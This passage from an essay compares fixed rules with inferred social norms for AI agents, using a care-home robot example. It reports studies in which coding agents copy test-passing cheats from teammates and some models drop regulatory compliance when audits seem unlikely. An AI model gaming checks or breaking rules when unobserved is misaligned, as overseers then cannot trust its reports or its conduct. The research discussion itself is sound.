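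Of the agents that cheated after the bad example, 13.7 per cent described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4 per cent with a silent teammate. This looks like a learned norm, but the agents may only have repeated the message they had just read, which said that everyone cheats. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) warns that models' explanations of their own conformity probably reflect patterns in their training text rather than their real motives.

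Further experiments could separate the three explanations. Researchers could rule out learning the method from teammates by describing the cheat to every agent in advance and varying only whether teammates use it. They could rule out the incentive by telling agents that hidden tests will decide their own result, so cheating would not help them. If an agent still cheats more when its teammates do, it is probably following what it takes to be a norm. A learned norm, unlike a learned method, should also carry over to a new task that calls for a different kind of shortcut.

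Researchers can also test whether agents care about norms by varying who sees their choices. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Each model had a preference and was then told that other members wanted the opposite. Neither fruit was correct, so the others' opinions carried little information. Four models still gave in more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was secret. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so once the researchers added that the vote would affect later evaluations, though the threat of evaluation is itself an incentive. Nobody seems to have compared secret and public conditions for the kind of cheating that Vaid studied.

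### Groups that get stuck

A group can also settle on a position that its members would not choose from an even start. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the current opinions of everyone else in their group and asked them to pick one of two opinions. Let m be the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent picked the first was close to

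P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion.

A small difference in how strongly agents lean toward an opinion can determine whether a group recovers from a bad start. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only about 8 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the group supports the second. A large group that starts with that majority stays stuck, with roughly 94 per cent holding the opinion its members lean against. If h is 0.3, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 77 per cent of the time, and a large group that starts with 90 per cent supporting the second eventually shifts to the first.

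For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against. De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" only to describe groups in this state. The agents had no memory and faced no sanctions, so the experiment is more about conformity in general than about norms.

Conformity can also spread good behaviour. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game about contributing to a common pool. A Qwen model that never cooperated when left to itself cooperated fully in a group with four cooperative models and an elected manager. An agent with a fixed rule of not contributing would have stayed uncooperative. However, the manager may have caused part of the Qwen model's change, and without anyone to enforce cooperation, good influence was not enough in a group with two defectors.

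More capable models may be harder to lead astray. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), larger models conformed less to a unanimous wrong majority, and all models conformed more on harder tasks. Difficulty also matters for cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied chains of coding agents that each use the previous agent's passing work as examples. They derived a condition for a rare cheat to become more common, which is that

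k·θ / u > 1.

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it successfully adopts the cheat when exactly one example contains it, and u is the chance that the agent passes without having seen a cheat. With five examples and a 10 per cent chance of adoption, the cheat dies out if honest work passes 80 per cent of the time (a ratio of 0.625) but spreads if honest work passes only 30 per cent of the time (a ratio of about 1.67). Vaid's tasks were an extreme case, because honest code never passed.

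### Fixed rules as protection

Fixed rules prevent an agent from learning to cheat from its neighbours, because nothing it observes changes those rules. A robot with fixed rules does its rounds even if every colleague skips them, and it doesn't need a way to tell which norms are bad.

Such a rule protects the agent's own conduct, but it may do little for the rest of the group. A quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were always honest, but when they kept quiet, cheating still spread to 30 per cent of the others. The honest agents' failures may even have encouraged the others to cheat. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating stayed at 12 per cent. Warnings were less effective once the cheat had been accepted. In teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 per cent did if the record already showed it as accepted.

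A fixed rule also protects an agent only in the cases it covers. A robot forbidden to sign for rounds it hasn't done may still copy its colleagues when they switch off the call bells. The rule must be sound, too. "Do as the senior nurse does" is a fixed rule, but following it in this home leads to the false log. Vaid's extra sentence about acceptance accurately described the system and was added by the people running it, yet it was enough to start the cheating.

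Writing a rule into an agent's instructions doesn't make the agent a fixed-rule agent, either. All of Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating, and most dropped it after one example of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much more like a fixed-rule agent, but this may not hold for other Claude models or other kinds of cheating. Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats in up to 85 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

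Vaid's experiments can't show how much the rule reduced the spread of cheating, because every agent had it. Measuring that would require giving the rule to only some agents, and showing an accepted cheat to half the agents with the rule and half of those without it. The nearest evidence is on related questions, such as how cheating starts in a single agent. Hu and colleagues trained models with a check that was easy to fool, and found that an explicit prohibition delayed and reduced cheating without preventing it.

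In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how well an explicit rule holds up under various pressures. Twelve models had to choose a supplier for an office purchase covered by a new regulation. Suppliers with the relevant environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated plainly that the regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was small, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent, so this model was treating the rule as one expense to weigh against others.

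The researchers then worded the regulation more neutrally and told the models what had happened to another company. When enforcement was weak, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that the company had been fined raised its compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. Telling the models that the company had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the twelve. An additional instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked helped some models much more than others. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure from users, it raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok and 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Only two of the nine involved claims about what others do or get away with, so these averages only partly measure resistance to bad examples.

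A rule may be harder to weaken if a separate program or reviewer enforces it. Hu and colleagues found that independent AI reviewers blocked most cheats before delivery but also rejected some honest solutions. A preset rule for the care robot has the same drawback, because staff sometimes skip rounds for good reasons.

Suppose that in 30 per cent of homes the residents have asked not to be woken, and a robot that does the rounds anyway loses 1 point. In another 5 per cent the staff skip the rounds out of laziness, and a robot that copies them loses 10. A robot that always adopts the local norm then loses 0.5 points on average, while one that always does the rounds loses 0.3. The robot with the preset rule does better, even though most of the norms it ignores are good.

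By Heiner's reliability condition, the robot should depart from the rule only if it is at least about 1.7 times (10 × 0.05/0.30) as likely to skip the rounds in a considerate home as in a lazy one. If joining the lazy staff lost 100 points, it would need to be about 17 times as likely. A robot that perfectly infers and follows every local norm skips the rounds in both homes, so its ratio is exactly 1.

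## Combining fixed limits with inferred norms

A robot that infers how its care home works can still have a fixed rule against signing for rounds it hasn't done. Designers can therefore combine the two approaches, fixing some decisions in advance and leaving others to inference. The fixed-rule agent here is mostly one with preset rules, since designers seldom know what a particular home enforces. The disagreement is about how much to fix and where the fixed rules should come from.

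### The case for inference

Hadfield would fix very little of the content of an agent's norms. In the talk criticising static constitutions, Hadfield argued that a person dropped into any human community could work out which behaviour it accepts without a list of its norms, and that AI agents need the same general ability. This ability, called normative competence, consists of detecting sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting.

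Someone in the audience asked whether developers could learn people's understanding of the norms by training on their feedback. Hadfield agreed that people have such an understanding, but replied that an agent has to keep observing because norms can change, as those about wearing masks did repeatedly during the COVID pandemic.

Hadfield also argues that written principles need someone to interpret them. A phrase like "due process" has to be very general to last for centuries, so societies also have courts, with rules about which evidence counts, who may argue and how judges settle disagreements. A model trained on a constitution has written principles but no court to interpret them.

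Hadfield therefore wants to build institutions that AI agents can consult, such as collections of rulings, and services that classify actions as acceptable or not in real time. Juries of ordinary citizens could supply some of the judgments. In Hadfield's account, a source is authoritative only because everybody knows that everybody else will consult it before deciding what to punish. If that is right, a robot manufacturer can't create an authoritative source just by publishing a database, because the staff and residents would have to go by it too.

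With a source like this, a norm-inferring agent could do almost as well as an agent told the norm, at least on questions it thinks to ask. The gain could be large, since telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five in six of its failures in *NormGym*. An agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it incurs at least one more sanction per rule than an agent told the norm, even if it learns perfectly. An agent that can look up a ruling can avoid that extra sanction.

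An agent that predicts sanctions well can also use those predictions to work out which violations will go unpunished. Gemini 3 Flash did something like this when it was told that audits were unlikely. A designer who relies on inference still has to give the agent a motive to follow the norms it infers, even when nobody is watching.

Another member of the audience worried that institutions stay tied to human interests partly because they need people to run them, and that AI agents could remove this tie. Hadfield answered that an agent can follow human institutions without voting, judging or sitting on juries, but conceded that corporations, which are also artificial entities, have influenced the institutions meant to control them.

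### The case for stated rules

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose taking the fixed limits from the law. Their agents loyally serve the people they work for, but refuse illegal orders and won't use illegal means for a lawful purpose. They call an agent that is loyal but lacks these limits an "AI henchman". They are most concerned about henchmen in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits and where human employees might refuse an unlawful order that a henchman would carry out.

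O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the laws that apply, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Current models can already read statutes. They don't want engineers to translate a few laws into code, which is how many legal scholars had imagined law-abiding machines.

Their main argument is legitimacy. Elected legislatures make laws and independent courts can review them, whereas a small and unrepresentative group of developers chooses the values that companies train into models. Law also has practical advantages over ethics. People largely agree on its sources, its rules tend to be clearer, and it has established procedures for resolving disputes about its meaning.

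These advantages make an agent easier to check. An inspector can compare its conduct with a statute, but would find it much harder to tell whether it had read a household's mood correctly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a regulator could test agents before deployment and require a minimum score, at least for sensitive government work. If agents then obeyed the law reliably, the state would need fewer investigations and so would intrude less into people's private affairs.

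They don't claim that law should be the only constraint. Many immoral acts are legal, and the law sometimes requires people to support things they consider immoral. A care robot could obey every law and still be rude, careless with secrets and unbearable to live with.

Obeying the law too strictly is also a problem. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could give force to rules that officials rarely enforce, in ways legislators never intended. They conclude that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. But statutes don't specify when people tolerate a breach, so an agent with some leeway would have to infer this.

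### Two remedies for the same failure

Both sides discuss a mistake that Google's Gemini made in early 2024. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, it drew racially diverse ones, because Google had tried to make its images of people more varied. O'Keefe and colleagues use the incident to show how controversial it is when developers' values override lawful requests. Hadfield uses it to show a lack of normative competence. A human illustrator would have known not to draw the soldiers this way, or would have asked whether the client was a history professor or was casting a musical.

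Both diagnoses are plausible, but following the law alone would not have produced the right picture, since either version is normally legal. O'Keefe's agent would do what the user intended, which it would have to infer from the request. The law mainly prevents the developer's preferences from interfering.

The law itself relies on social norms. Courts often ask whether someone took reasonable care, and according to the workshop report, human jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to how expensive or effective it would be. Language models do the same. An agent that judged reasonableness this way might excuse the night staff for skipping their rounds if most homes nearby skipped them too.

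A law-following agent therefore has a fixed commitment to the law, but it is not strictly a fixed-rule agent, because it looks up what the law is and sometimes has to predict what a court would decide. Hadfield's agent also predicts how institutions will classify its actions. The two proposals differ mostly in which evidence the agent uses. Hadfield's agent considers custom, gossip and scoldings as well as the statutes and judgments that a law-following agent relies on.

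Whether agents that infer norms are at a disadvantage probably depends on the norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state precisely, from implicit ones, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. Laws are explicit, while the norm for how close to stand during a conversation is implicit. People enforce many implicit norms without being able to explain them. No one can simply give a robot a fixed distance to wait from a resident's bed, because the right distance depends on who is in the bed and what the robot is there to do. For norms like these, giving the agent a fixed rule is hardly a realistic alternative to having it infer the norm.

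### Norms for each role

Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that people should live by rules they could justify to one another. Contractualists about AI would have the people affected decide together which roles AI systems should have and which norms to state for each role. A personal assistant should protect its user's privacy, for example, while a system that decides on welfare benefits should give reasons that claimants can contest.

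A highly autonomous system would treat the norms of its role as a contract with gaps. Focusing on its role makes inference easier, since a care robot has to learn what people expect of a care assistant rather than everything that everyone values. The system would consider several readings of an ambiguous norm, and if they led to different actions, it would ask people for guidance.

Critics doubt that limiting an agent to the norms of one role makes inference easy enough. An agent that follows only the letter of its norms will do so even when that defeats their purpose. To follow their purpose, it must deeply understand the people who wrote them, which may be as hard as understanding human values in general. Supporters reply that the unspoken terms of one role, including limits on how much power to seek, should be much easier to learn than the preferences of a whole society.

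Another objection is that human rules depend on human limits. Rules on lobbying were written for lobbyists who get tired and can meet only so many politicians. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same problem for law, noting that actions that are harmless when people take them may do damage at an AI system's speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around safeguards designed to stop people manipulating financial markets. This objection applies to both fixed rules and inferred norms, because both are based on how people regulate people.

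Collective decisions can also go wrong. By simple majority, 60 per cent of the public could approve norms that exploit the other 40 per cent, but requiring unanimity would leave almost everything undecided. Some critics doubt that anyone knows enough about societies to design good roles for AI before it arrives. Supporters would introduce AI gradually into roles that people already understand, and let it propose changes to norms but not enact them. They concede that this would be much harder if automation came suddenly.

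### How developers divide the work

Developers already combine the two approaches. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to the announcement, more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

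The revised Spec still has a clear order of authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Following relevant social norms is a new default, so the Spec includes inferred norms but ranks them below OpenAI's boundaries.

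The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found no change in the red lines, which mark what models must never do. Users can explicitly override some of the principles below the red lines, and context alone can override the weakest guidelines. Controlling side effects, which would cover the vase in the robot's path, used to be a top-level requirement, but users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change but notes that an assessment by the AI model Opus found no functional difference, given what users could already do.

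Some of the new rules replace an inference that a model could easily get wrong. For example, models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if there are signs that they are in a simulation. A fixed rule makes sense here under Heiner's reliability condition, because a model that wrongly takes the world for a simulation can do great harm, while one that is needlessly careful in a simulation loses little.

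The Spec also limits how models may act on their inferences about users. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's control over their own life. If someone seems likely to regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the person's decision. It should also check with the person when they might not stand by a request on reflection. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

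Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model with good character might refuse to switch off the residents' call bells even if nobody had thought to forbid it, though a written rule is easier for an outsider to check. Either way, the model has to learn the behaviour in training and may learn it imperfectly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

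### Four layers on the night shift

The care home example shows how such a combination could work. At two in the morning, the night staff are skipping the rounds, and the robot is new. It goes through four layers in order.

1. It checks its fixed limits. It may never record a check that nobody made, or get a colleague to record one. This rules out the false log, but doesn't settle whether to do the round.
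2. It looks up the stated rules. The home's policy is to check every resident every two hours, unless the care plan records that the resident has asked not to be woken.
3. It infers local norms. From the staff it learns to open doors slowly and leave the lights off. It also notices that they skip the rounds, either out of consideration or because they are lazy.
4. If it is still unsure, it asks the resident at breakfast. Until then it takes the cautious option and looks in quietly.

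In the earlier example, residents had asked not to be woken in 30 per cent of homes, and staff were lazy in another 5 per cent. A robot lost 1 point for doing the rounds in a home of the first kind and 10 points for skipping them in a home of the second. Suppose also that care plans record the residents' request in 80 per cent of the homes where they made one, that staff have entered a false request in 10 per cent of the homes where they are lazy, and that the robot loses 0.2 points by asking, including for any disturbance before the answer.

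| What the robot does | Average loss per home |
|---|---|
| Follows the local norm | 0.50 |
| Always does the rounds | 0.30 |
| Does the rounds unless the care plan records a request | 0.11 |
| Also asks whenever the plan records nothing | 0.20 |
| Also asks, but only if the staff skip the rounds | 0.07 |

The robot avoids most of the loss by looking up the stated rule. The remaining loss is 0.06 from considerate homes with incomplete plans and 0.05 from lazy homes with false plans. Asking whenever the plan states no rule makes things worse, because the robot then questions residents in 75.5 per cent of homes, mostly where the staff do the rounds and nothing is in doubt. If it asks only where the staff skip the rounds, it questions residents in 10.5 per cent of homes.

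Inference is therefore valuable here even though the robot never acts directly on the inferred norm, because the staff's behaviour is a good reason for the robot to ask about the rounds, even if it is a poor reason to skip them.

These figures don't include the fixed limit, which has two further benefits. If the robot wrongly skips a round, a manager can find the mistake in the log. And once colleagues know that the robot will never sign for a round nobody did, they have little reason to press it to. The limit thus gives the robot some of the advantage of a committed agent while leaving it flexible about everything else.

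### Loopholes, conflicts and delay

A robot that trusts the care plan gives lazy staff a reason to falsify it. If staff falsified it in every lazy home, the robot in the last row of the table would lose about 0.51, slightly more than a robot that copied its colleagues. Once about 57 per cent of lazy homes have false entries, it does worse than a robot that always does the rounds.

The robot can close this loophole by confirming recorded requests with the residents. It then asks in every home where the staff skip the rounds, which is 35 per cent of homes, and loses 0.07 on average, however many entries are false. This works only if the residents can answer. Many people in care homes have dementia, and the robot would have to ask their families, who take longer to reach.

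The fixed limit has loopholes too. A robot could open a door for half a second, see a shape under the blanket and record a check. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, models should follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, and shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. But to know the spirit of "check", the robot has to infer what people mean by it. In a home where the staff call a glance from the corridor a check, it may infer that a glance is enough. The bad local norm then weakens a limit that was meant to hold regardless of local norms.

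Designers have to foresee more exceptions when they define a limit more precisely. For example, defining a check as standing by the bed and watching the resident breathe for 20 seconds makes it much harder to reinterpret, but the definition fails if a resident falls asleep in an armchair.

Layers can also conflict, and if the higher layer always takes priority, an outdated policy overrides good local evidence. Suppose the home's managers agreed last month to check healthy residents only twice a night, but nobody has updated the policy. The robot keeps waking people every two hours, just as an agent with preset rules would. It can report the mismatch, but that helps only if somebody reads the report. Two fixed limits can also conflict. A robot that must never enter a bedroom without consent and must never leave a resident unchecked can't satisfy both when the resident is asleep. Ranking the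 limits solves this if the designers anticipated the case.

Asking takes time, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent would be far less efficient if it consulted a human lawyer on every legal question. The care robot can work out when asking is worthwhile. If the plan doesn't cover the rounds and the staff skip them, the chance that they are being considerate is about 57 per cent (6 out of 10.5). Doing the round then loses 0.57 on average, skipping it loses about 4.3, and asking loses 0.2. If asking lost more than 0.57, the robot should do the round without asking. It should also help at once, without asking, if the resident is choking.

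Sometimes an agent has no cautious option to fall back on. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. In the care home, looking in quietly is usually safe, but a machine in the doorway may terrify a resident with severe anxiety, while another resident may need help before morning. The designer has to decide in advance which mistake is worse, and a default that is right for most residents will be wrong for some.
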